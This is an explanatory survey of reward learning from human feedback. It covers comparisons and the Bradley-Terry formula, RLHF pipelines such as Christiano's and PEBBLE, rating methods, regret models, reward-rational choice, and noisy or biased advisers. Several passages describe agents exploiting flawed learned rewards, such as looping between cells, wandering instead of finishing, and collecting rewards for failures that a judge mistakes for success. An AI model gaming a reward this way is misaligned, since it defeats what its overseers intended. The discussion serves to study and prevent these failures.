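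An adviser who answers "the left one is better" gives one bit of information, which does not show how much better the left robot was or whether the adviser liked its speed or its posture. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that if both clips are bad, the adviser can call them equal but cannot say that they are bad. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call comparison a very limited way to give feedback. Comparison has become so common that many researchers use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, to mean learning from comparisons alone.

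### From answers to a reward model

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards of two clips according to the reward model. The usual formula for predicting the answer comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that only the difference between the totals matters, and that each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of the first clip by e, about 2.72:

P / (1 − P) = exp(R₁ − R₂)

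Solving for P, the probability that the adviser prefers the first clip, gives

P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

With totals of 3 and 2, the odds are 2.72 to 1 and P is 0.73. With totals of 13 and 12, P is still 0.73, because the factor exp(10) appears in every term and cancels. Doubling the first totals to 6 and 4 raises P to 0.88, so the scale of the rewards also reflects how consistent the adviser is. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

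To train the model, the algorithm looks for rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(the clip that the adviser preferred)

If one clip has a total of 3 and the other has 2, the adviser's answer adds 0.31 to the loss when it favours the first clip and 1.31 when it favours the second. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the difference in totals is 1 minus the predicted probability of the answer, which is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip and moves the two totals closer together. T-REX uses the same loss for its ranked demonstrations. The adviser judges only whole clips, so the model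 has to learn from many of them which steps made the difference.

Repeated answers can also reveal how much better one clip is. If 73 of 100 answers favour the first clip, the difference in reward is about 1. If all 100 do, it could be any large number. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why the size of the difference matters. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. An adviser who compares outcomes and never makes a mistake prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the agent cannot learn from the answers whether to gamble. A reward model can learn the size of the prize only if the answers are sometimes inconsistent and the inconsistency follows the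 assumed formula.

The constant that cancels in the formula can still ruin the agent's behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives −1 for every step in the corridor, so the agent walks straight to the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward adds 8 to the total of any four-step clip. This changes no predicted answer, so comparisons of such clips cannot distinguish the new reward model from the old one. But the agent now earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 3.44 and wandering forever earns 10, so the agent stays away from the goal. Designers often avoid this problem by making all episodes equally long.

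### Asking while the agent learns

Christiano and colleagues combined the reward model with a learning agent in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps those on which three reward models disagree most.
3. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they cannot be compared. The program discards answers of the last kind.
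4. The three reward models train on the answers collected so far, and the program averages their predictions.
5. The agent learns from the averaged reward with a policy-gradient method and goes on acting.

All of this happens at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they work even when the reward changes. To allow for mistakes, they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of an answer never exceeds 0.95.

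The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward that the agent could not see, which was used to measure its performance. In some runs, contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. In other runs, a program made the comparisons using the true reward.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to success. On all but one task, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where people's answers were more useful because they had been told to prefer clips where the robot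 stood upright.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the true score, because an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. These comparisons are rough, since each result with human answers comes from a single run.

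The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

The timing of the questions mattered. If all the answers came from the start of training, the reward model had no data on the situations that a better agent reaches. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. Asking about pairs on which the reward models disagreed helped less reliably, and on some tasks it worked worse than asking about pairs chosen at random.

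Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari. A program supplied exact scores, so the experiment tested how easily a network learns from each kind of answer. The finding that people compare more consistently than they score is based on the researchers' experience with their own tasks.

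### Fewer questions with PEBBLE

People compared less than 1% of what these agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so they saw little to gain from asking even fewer questions. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) still considered human time the main obstacle and made three changes in *PEBBLE*.

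First, the agent explores before anyone answers a question. An untrained agent in the corridor mostly dithers around cells 0 and 1, so a person comparing its clips would have little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore begins with a reward for novelty:

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest state to s among those the agent has visited. The reward is high in states the agent has rarely visited, so its clips soon show a wider range of behaviour.

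Second, the agent keeps all its experience. The policy-gradient methods in the earlier system learn mostly from recent behaviour and need a lot of it. PEBBLE uses an actor-critic method that learns from a replay memory. The rewards stored there go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all after each round of questions. Third, PEBBLE asks about the pairs for which the predicted answer is closest to 50–50.

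With 1,400 answers from a program, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues' own version of the earlier method fell short of its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched an agent trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. Exploring first also improved the earlier method on two of the three walking and running tasks. Recalculating the stored rewards made a large difference on the one task where Lee and colleagues tested it separately.

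The program always answered in line with the true reward. The only human advisers were the researchers, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The earlier backflip took 900, but that robot had to land upright and repeat the move, which probably accounts for some of the difference. In a more useful demonstration, the researchers used 200 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum programmed reward by walking on one.

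### Ratings instead of comparisons

Other researchers have tried to get more information from each answer. Wilde and colleagues (2021) let people say how strongly they preferred one clip, which worked better than a plain choice. In rating-based methods, the adviser rates one clip at a time, using classes such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A rating on a five-class scale can convey 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison, which also requires watching two clips. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues in which people found ratings less tiring than comparisons. Choosing among a few classes is easier than giving an exact score, so this finding may be consistent with that of Christiano and colleagues.

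Kharyal and colleagues' method is called R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. It draws one clip from each class, uses the reward model to predict their returns, ranks them, and compares the predicted ranks with the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference:

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

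Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no gradient for training a network. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually with the predicted returns. The older method of White and colleagues needs fixed boundaries between the classes and pulls all clips in a class towards the same predicted return. R4 does neither, and it lets advisers add or merge classes as the agent improves.

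R4 discards some of the information in a rating. Its loss depends only on the order of the predicted returns, so adding a constant to the reward at every step again leaves the loss unchanged if the clips are equally long. An adviser can now say that two clips are both bad, but the model learns only that they are worse than the clips in higher classes.

In tests with simulated advisers on six tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than PEBBLE and three other methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Each method received the same number of answers, although a comparison requires watching two clips. The simulated ratings contained no mistakes, which suits R4 because its guarantees assume that every clip is in the right class.

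Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two robot tasks. They chose their own scales, of 4 to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still beat the older rating method on both tasks (p < 0.006) and did nearly as well as with simulated ratings. The participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. No participants gave comparisons, so the study supports R4 over another rating method but doesn't show whether comparisons would have worked less well. Most work in the area still offers less human evidence than this. According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested with people other than their authors.

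### Reward collected or decisions made?

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, because it leaves out everything before and after the clip. They argue that people judge how far the behaviour departs from the best decisions, which they measure by regret:

regret = V\*(start) − [reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

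V\* is the state value under the best policy. This version applies where each action has only one possible outcome. In general, regret is the negative of the sum of the advantages in the clip, measured under the best policy. An adviser who judges by regret therefore disapproves of buying a lottery ticket even when the ticket wins. To predict the answers, Knox and colleagues put negative regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of total reward.

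Their main example has the same numbers as the following one in the corridor, if every step costs 1 and there is no discounting:

| Clip | Partial return | V\* at start | V\* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0, right from cell 1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Left from cell 2, left from cell 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

People should choose each clip half the time if they judge by partial return, but the first clip 98% of the time if they judge by regret. The second prediction seems much closer to what anyone would do. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far.

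To test this on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery, with rewards in dollars. After excluding those who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started. The partial-return model ignores this change in position.

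The regret model also predicted people's answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. This means that it gave people's answers a probability of roughly 57%, while the partial-return model gave them roughly 54%. Even with the regret model, much of what people chose remains unexplained. Part of the reason may be that the model assumes people can recognise good decisions, but the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to find.

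The choice of model mattered most when answers were scarce. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often than the partial-return model, while with about 180 or more, both models did. Without some clips that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to help it, the partial-return model produced a policy worse than moving at random. All this evidence comes from one small game. In larger tasks the regret model is harder to use, because V\* depends on the reward that the algorithm is still learning.

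### Fitting the wrong model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why algorithms based on partial return work so well even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the sums into the same formula. An algorithm that treats these numbers as rewards will therefore learn advantages if people's answers depend on advantages.

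Mistaking advantages for rewards does no harm if the advantages are learned perfectly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards maximises its total reward by taking the best action in every state. Shaping the original reward with the ideal potential produces this same reward, and agents learn faster from it than from the original. But the agent does not need reinforcement learning, since it could take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

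Errors in the learned numbers can bring back positive circuits. In the corridor with its original reward and γ = 0.9, the advantage is 0 for moving right and −0.19 for moving left from cell 3. If the learned numbers are all 0.2 too high, which comparisons of equally long clips may fail to reveal, the rewards for these moves become 0.2 and 0.01. An agent that adds up these rewards then gets more by going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 than by finishing. An agent that chooses the action with the highest number in each cell still walks to the goal.

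Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated answers based on regret. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the presence or absence of a profitable loop in the learned rewards correctly predicted which agent did better. The researchers also found that letting clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward fixed at 0, is a partial remedy. The extra steps give the model a fixed reference point, which moves the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The researchers warn that some arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing often remains.

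Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of making advisers follow a chosen model. The first gave them the information needed to apply the model. This requires knowing the true reward, so it can only show what is possible. The second trained them to use the model, and the third changed the wording of the question. Changing the wording would take the least effort, but it had significant effects only for certain combinations of model and setting.

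### Comparing the answers of language models

The most influential use of comparisons has been in training large language models. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to summarising text in 2019. OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and the language model learns by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score highly. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gets its reward after the last one.

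In the terms of the corridor example, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. This removes most of the dispute about regret, because two responses to the same prompt start from the same state. V\* therefore cancels when the formula subtracts one regret from the other, leaving only the difference between the two action values. If the task ends with the response, the action value equals the reward, and both models predict the same answers.

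Whether the score is a reward or an advantage also matters for language models, because a conversation continues after each response. Most systems train the model to maximise the score of its next response, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the model would then ignore the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, the choice makes sense because people have already taken the later turns into account. For example, if someone prefers a response that asks a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later, the score of that response already reflects the better answer, so the model does not have to look ahead.

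By 2026, language models also learned from other kinds of judgement. Kharyal and colleagues mention two 2025 methods that train reward models for language models on graded or ranked answers. ADVISD needs no human answers. Human comparisons remain most useful where no program can check the result, for instance in judging which of two explanations is clearer. These comparisons depend on the person noticing flaws in a response that looks good.

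## One model for several kinds of advice

Someone teaching a household robot may show it how to load a dishwasher, push its arm away from a glass, and later say which of two attempts was neater. Most of the methods described so far can use only one or two of these kinds of advice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat them all as the same kind of evidence. In their model, every piece of advice is a choice from a set of options, each option stands for some behaviour, and the adviser tends to choose options whose behaviour has a high reward. The agent can then infer the reward from the choice.

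### The formula and its cases

Let r(c) be the total reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, or the average if it stands for several behaviours. The probability that the adviser chooses c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the adviser picks the better ones. Researchers call this assumption noisily rational choice or Boltzmann rationality. With two options and β at 1, it is the Bradley-Terry formula. The main kinds of advice differ only in their options and in what the options stand for:

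| Advice | Options | Behaviour each option stands for | Probability of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself | exp(βr₁) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)] |
| Demonstration | Everything the adviser could have performed | The performance itself | exp(βr(shown)) / Σ exp(βr(any performance)) |
| Correction | Every push the adviser could have given | The robot's planned path, bent by the push | exp(βr(path after this push)) / Σ exp(βr(path after any push)) |
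| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned | exp(βr(stop)) / [exp(βr(stop)) + exp(βr(carry on))] |

A person correcting the robot moves its arm at only one moment, so the program smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to pass through the new position and treats the result as what the person wanted. If the person switches the robot off, the program treats this as a choice to stop it rather than let it do what it would otherwise have done.

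Praise fits the formula less literally. "Good" stands for what the robot did and "bad" for what the adviser had expected it to do. This agrees with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judged a virtual dog against its earlier behaviour. For an instruction, the options are all the things the person might have said, so the formula also captures what can be inferred from what they didn't say. For example, a robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

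Even a programmed reward can count as advice, because the designer chose it from many possible rewards with certain situations in mind. Jeon and colleagues give an example where a robot arm must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. The designer's reward produced good paths in two settings, but it was consistent with many other rewards that produced bad paths elsewhere. Adding one improved path and one comparison left only rewards that produced the right path in four settings. The researchers supplied this advice themselves, so the example shows how the inference works but not how well people would give such advice.

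### Two pieces of advice in the corridor

Suppose the adviser wants the corridor agent to finish in a particular cell, but the agent does not know which. The reward for a behaviour is minus the distance between the cell where it ends and the target cell. At first, the agent considers each of the five cells equally likely to be the target.

The adviser watches two clips and prefers the one that ends in cell 4 to the one that ends in cell 1. If the adviser never makes mistakes, the target must be cell 3 or 4. Later, the adviser switches the agent off in cell 3 as it walks towards cell 4. This rules out only cell 4, so the two pieces of advice together show that the target is cell 3.

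If the adviser sometimes makes mistakes, the agent multiplies the probability of each target by the probability of the advice given that target, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 1, the probabilities are:

| Target | After the comparison | After switching off | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Cell 1 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Cell 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
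| Cell 3 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Cell 4 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Neither piece of advice alone makes cell 3 the most likely target. A single demonstration ending in cell 3 would give that cell a probability of 0.50 if the adviser could have ended in any of the five cells. It would provide almost as much evidence as the other two pieces of advice together, because the adviser would have chosen it over four alternatives.

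Multiplying in this way assumes that, for a given reward, each piece of advice is independent of the others. This is reasonable if the agent decides what kind of advice to ask for, but if the adviser decides, that choice is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues simulated an adviser who could either correct a robot near lava or switch it off. When every correction led through lava, switching the robot off was the better choice, and an agent that took the adviser's choice into account learned more about how bad lava was. But when the adviser chose at random, an agent that treated the choice as deliberate reached badly wrong conclusions.

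### What β means

At β = 0, the adviser chooses uniformly at random whatever the reward, so the agent learns nothing. As β becomes very large, the adviser always chooses the best option, so each piece of advice rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. A negative β would describe an adviser who prefers the worse options.

If the target is cell 3, a clip that ends in cell 4 is worth 1 more than a clip that ends in cell 1. The adviser prefers the better clip with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling β, so an agent that receives only one kind of advice can often leave β at 1 and adjust the scale of the learned reward instead. An agent that learns one reward from several kinds of advice can't do this for all of them at once, because the ratios between their β values determine how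 much each kind counts.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that an adviser's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about the adviser's mistakes, but the argument no longer applies if we know, for example, that the adviser always errs in the same direction.

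### Setting β too high or too low

Researchers often use the same β for every kind of advice. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave each adviser four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of advice for each reward, and chose the β that made this advice most probable. The agent then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of advice.

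In simulated grids with very error-prone advisers, this worked much better than setting β to 1 and about as well as knowing the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. A low β slows learning from good advice, but a high β can make the agent almost certain of something false when the adviser makes a mistake. In the corridor, for example, the true target, cell 3, starts with a probability of 0.20. If the adviser compares the two clips correctly, that probability rises to 0.36 with β at 1 and to 0.50 with β at 5. If the adviser gets the comparison wrong, it falls to 0.09 with β at 1 and to 0.002 with β at 5.

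Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low value for β. Griffith and colleagues recommended guessing high for their consistency parameter C, but their agent had plenty of labels and could also learn from the task reward, while Ghosal and colleagues' agent had only a few pieces of advice to learn from. If all the advice is correct, the true reward is among those that fit it best, whatever the value of β.

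Guessing a low β is less safe when the agent also uses it to decide what to ask for. In one simulation, the adviser was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). An agent that assumed a β of 1 for everything underrated comparisons and asked the wrong questions.

Seven people then gave Ghosal and colleagues five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Estimating β improved what the agent learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the agent could choose between the two types of feedback. But the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, so the benefit would probably be smaller with good controls. The method also requires people to pursue a reward someone else has given them, which may be harder to arrange outside a grid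 game.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later?

A common approach is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found support for this in simulated grids where the agent could choose which kind of advice to request. Demonstrations quickly narrowed down the possible rewards but soon stopped adding much. Comparisons were slower but eventually distinguished between rewards that demonstrations could not separate. Using both let the agent narrow down the rewards quickly and still distinguish between those that remained.

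The simulated advisers in that experiment made no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that when β is the same for both kinds of advice, demonstrations are more informative if β is high, and comparisons are more informative if it is low.

In the corridor, for example, a perfect demonstration conveys 2.3 bits because it identifies one of five targets, while a comparison can never convey more than one bit. But a very unreliable demonstrator may end almost anywhere, including the middle cells, which reveal little about the target. The agent can avoid this by asking for a comparison between the two ends of the corridor. As β approaches zero, that comparison conveys about 1.6 times as much information as a demonstration.

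### Six kinds of advice in ten tasks

Few experiments have combined more than two or three kinds of advice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. Of its ten simulated tasks, six required a jointed body to run, hop or swim, three involved driving, and one used a robot arm.

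The advisers were programs too. Ratings and comparisons were computed from the true reward, and agents already trained on the task supplied the demonstrations and corrections. To produce descriptions, a program grouped similar recorded states and actions into 10,000 clusters and labeled each cluster with its average true reward. For each kind of advice, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 examples, then used it to train a new agent.

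Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations did better on the swimming task. Across the tasks, other kinds of advice matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which are the usual choice. On three tasks, some agents trained on advice performed as well as the agents that had supplied it. On the swimming task and one with a four-legged robot, agents trained on any of the six kinds of advice performed much worse than they could have with the true reward.

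The success of descriptions is hard to apply to people. Each description gave the exact average reward of a small group of states and actions, whereas a comparison showed only which of two clips of up to 50 steps was better. No person could say what a particular combination of joint angles and motor forces is worth, let alone 10,000 of them. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect. Their result may be better evidence of how much information each simulated answer contained than of which kind of advice to request from people.

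The researchers also added errors to the advice. Reward models trained on descriptions were the least affected, while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved an agent's performance, particularly with corrections, perhaps because the errors stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips. A reward model's similarity to the true reward was also a poor guide to how well it trained an agent. On the task with a human-like body, agents using the learned reward did almost as well as the trained ones, even though the learned and true rewards were only weakly correlated.

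### Combining the six kinds

Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of advice by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. One version gave more weight to models whose predictions seemed more certain. On a running task with a two-legged "half-cheetah", the combination did as well as the best single kind. On a walking task, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests on the half-cheetah, every pair of kinds that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone, while including corrections tended to lower the score.

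These mixed results do not count directly against Jeon and colleagues' proposal to look for one reward that explains all the advice. If six separate models are averaged, a bad one distorts the result even where the other five agree. Mehta and Losey had earlier trained a single reward model on two or three kinds of advice, but these experiments did not test that approach with all six.

### What each kind asks of a person

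The conceptual framework by Metz and colleagues, from the same research group, describes advice in more detail than a set of options can. Its nine dimensions cover:

- the adviser's intention
- whether the advice is explicit
- whether the agent asked for it
- whether it concerns one behaviour or a relation between several
- whether it is about particular behaviours or general features
- whether the adviser saw the behaviour or imagined it
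- how long a stretch it covers
- how finely graded it is
- whether it comes alone or with other advice

On these dimensions, the six simulated kinds make very different demands. (Comparisons of descriptions combine the demands of two rows in this table.)

| Advice | What the person has to do | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Judge one behaviour they have seen on a fixed scale | Roughly how good that behaviour is |
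| Comparison | Judge two behaviours they have seen against each other | Which is better, but not whether either is good |
| Correction | Notice a fault and produce something better | A better behaviour close to the agent's own |
| Demonstration | Imagine good behaviour and perform it | Good behaviour in situations it may never have reached |
| Description | State a general view about a feature | What to do in many situations at once |

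Whether the agent asked for advice affects how it should interpret silence. When users give feedback without being asked, saying nothing is one of their options, in Jeon and colleagues' terms. If a chatbot's users can click thumbs up or thumbs down but rarely do, a click probably means that they were very pleased or very annoyed. The same click in answer to a direct question is weaker evidence of strong feelings.

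The framework also proposes seven measures of how well people can express themselves and how well an agent can learn from their advice. These aims can conflict. A spoken remark such as "you could have damaged the glasses" contains a reason and a warning, but a program that only classifies its tone would reduce it to a score of −1.

### Where the assumptions fail

To use the formula, a designer has to list the options the person chose from, but the agent can see them all only when the advice is a comparison. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead the agent to infer a worse reward. Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor wants to reach cell 4, but a locked door blocks it, so the demonstration ends in cell 3. An agent that knows about the door considers cells 3 and 4 equally likely targets, but one that doesn't considers cell 3 more than twice as likely at β =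 1, and further demonstrations make it more certain that the target is cell 3. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm on average, so designers do not have to eliminate every one.

The number of mistakes the formula predicts also depends on the list of options. If one option is worth 1 more than each of 100 others, an adviser with a β of 1 would choose it less than 3% of the time. A person who noticed only that option and one other might choose it easily. A β estimated from comparisons may therefore be far too low or too high for demonstrations, even if the person is equally careful with both.

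The second assumption is that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones and that equally bad mistakes are equally common. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that people's mistakes are systematically biased. If a demonstrator aims for cell 2 but habitually overshoots into cell 3, the formula treats this as evidence for cell 3 because it assigns overshooting and undershooting equal probability, and no positive β corrects the error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, so it can represent a person who makes the same mistake every time, and the program can adapt to that mistake. It predicted people's behaviour better than the standard formula in the paper's experiments, but the experiments did not test whether it also leads to better learned rewards.

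A single β also assumes that a person's reliability is stable. Lindner and El-Assady argue that advice depends on the person, the setting and the moment. A doctor may check a machine's answer more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone can tire during a long session. Their paper calls for research and reports no experiments, but Ghosal and colleagues' slippery controls illustrate part of the problem. The same people who compared paths almost perfectly were much less reliable when they had to demonstrate them. A separate β for each interface can account for this difference, but not for controls that always pull to one side.

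The main reason for keeping the formula is that it makes learning manageable, as Lindner and El-Assady concede. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes it as useful in practice despite criticism. The formula's defenders can also point out that it need not describe people exactly, as long as its errors are small enough for the agent to infer a good reward.

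Ghosal and colleagues' simulations support this defence in some cases. Estimating β helped when demonstrators were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments, although neither group followed the formula. It did not help when demonstrators were too optimistic about their chances. Even where it helped, an agent with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

The researchers also found that closely fitting someone's behaviour does not guarantee finding the right reward. The formula fitted extremely short-sighted demonstrators well, but about equally well under every reward the researchers tried.

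## Mistaken, inconsistent and hostile advisers

Some kinds of error in advice do more harm than others, though researchers usually call them all "noise". Someone comparing clips of the corridor agent may press the wrong key, get tired, misjudge a clip that is hard to see, decline to answer, or lie.

| Error | Example | Effect of more answers from the same adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Presses the wrong key in one comparison out of ten | Correct answers outvote the slips |
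| Fatigue | Errs in 5% of comparisons at first and in 45% after an hour | Each new answer adds less |
| Misleading appearance | Always misjudges clips that end in a dark cell | The mistake looks more certain |
| Skipped answer | Won't choose between two bad clips | The same gap remains |
| Falsehood | Reports the opposite of what they think | The lie looks more certain, unless the learner detects it |

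Measured human error rates vary widely. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study made almost no mistakes when comparing paths, students in Bignold and colleagues' study were wrong about half the time when judging a moving car, and online workers in Brown and colleagues' study fell in between. These studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined into a single human error rate. The task and the interface seem to affect error rates at least as much as the person does.

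### Why random slips are the mild case

Suppose a careful adviser would prefer the first of two clips with probability p, but flips a share e of all answers by accident. The first clip then wins with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

This probability differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Slips therefore shrink every preference by the same factor but reverse none as long as e is below one half. If p is 0.73, the probability is 0.68 when e is 0.1 and 0.55 when e is 0.4, so the adviser still picks the first clip more often than not.

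An agent needs more answers when some of them are wrong. For two clips of similar quality, the number needed to tell which is better grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. The agent needs about 1.6 times as many answers at an error rate of 10% as with no errors, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) argues that an agent trained on labels of "good" and "bad" eventually learns the right policy if correct labels outnumber wrong ones and feedback and time are unlimited. In its experiments, however, wrong labels seriously harmed Deep COACH's performance, especially when feedback was limited.

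By the same formula, an answer from the tired adviser in the table, who errs 45% of the time, is worth about an eightieth of an answer from the first minutes. Fatigue does further harm if the agent learns during the session, because the late questions then concern its most advanced behaviour, and the errors are concentrated in the answers that the final policy depends on.

Slips also distort the estimated size of preferences. With 10% of answers flipped, a reward model that doesn't account for slips would estimate a true difference of 1 as 0.78 and a true difference of 4 as 2.0. The order is right, but an agent that adds up rewards or weighs risks could still choose wrongly. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to flipping 5% of answers. This assumption prevents the distortion if the rate is right.

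If the designer knows the error rates, the correction can be exact. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent to operate desktop software. An AI model looked at the final screen and judged whether the task was complete. Let m be the share of successes that the judge misses and f the share of failures that it passes. The agent's reward for a verdict v of 1 or 0 is

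(v − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose the judge misses 10% of successes and passes 20% of failures. The agent then receives a reward of 1.14 for a verdict of "complete" and −0.29 for "incomplete", so the reward averages 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures. This method works only if the two error rates add up to less than 1. On three sets of desktop tasks, this reward raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than the raw verdicts did.

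Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the error rates by setting aside a third of their tasks and labelling the outcomes correctly. They did this separately for each operating system because the judge's accuracy varied between them. The correction works only on average, so if one kind of failure always looks like success on the final screen, the agent receives a reward of 1.14 every time it fails that way.

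### Five faulty advisers

Testing algorithms on people is slow, and people's true preferences are unknown. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built simulated advisers with known faults. They started with a perfect adviser, which always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and changed one thing at a time:

| Adviser | Fault |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses by the noisily rational formula, with β at 1 |
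| Mistake | Flips 10% of its answers at random |
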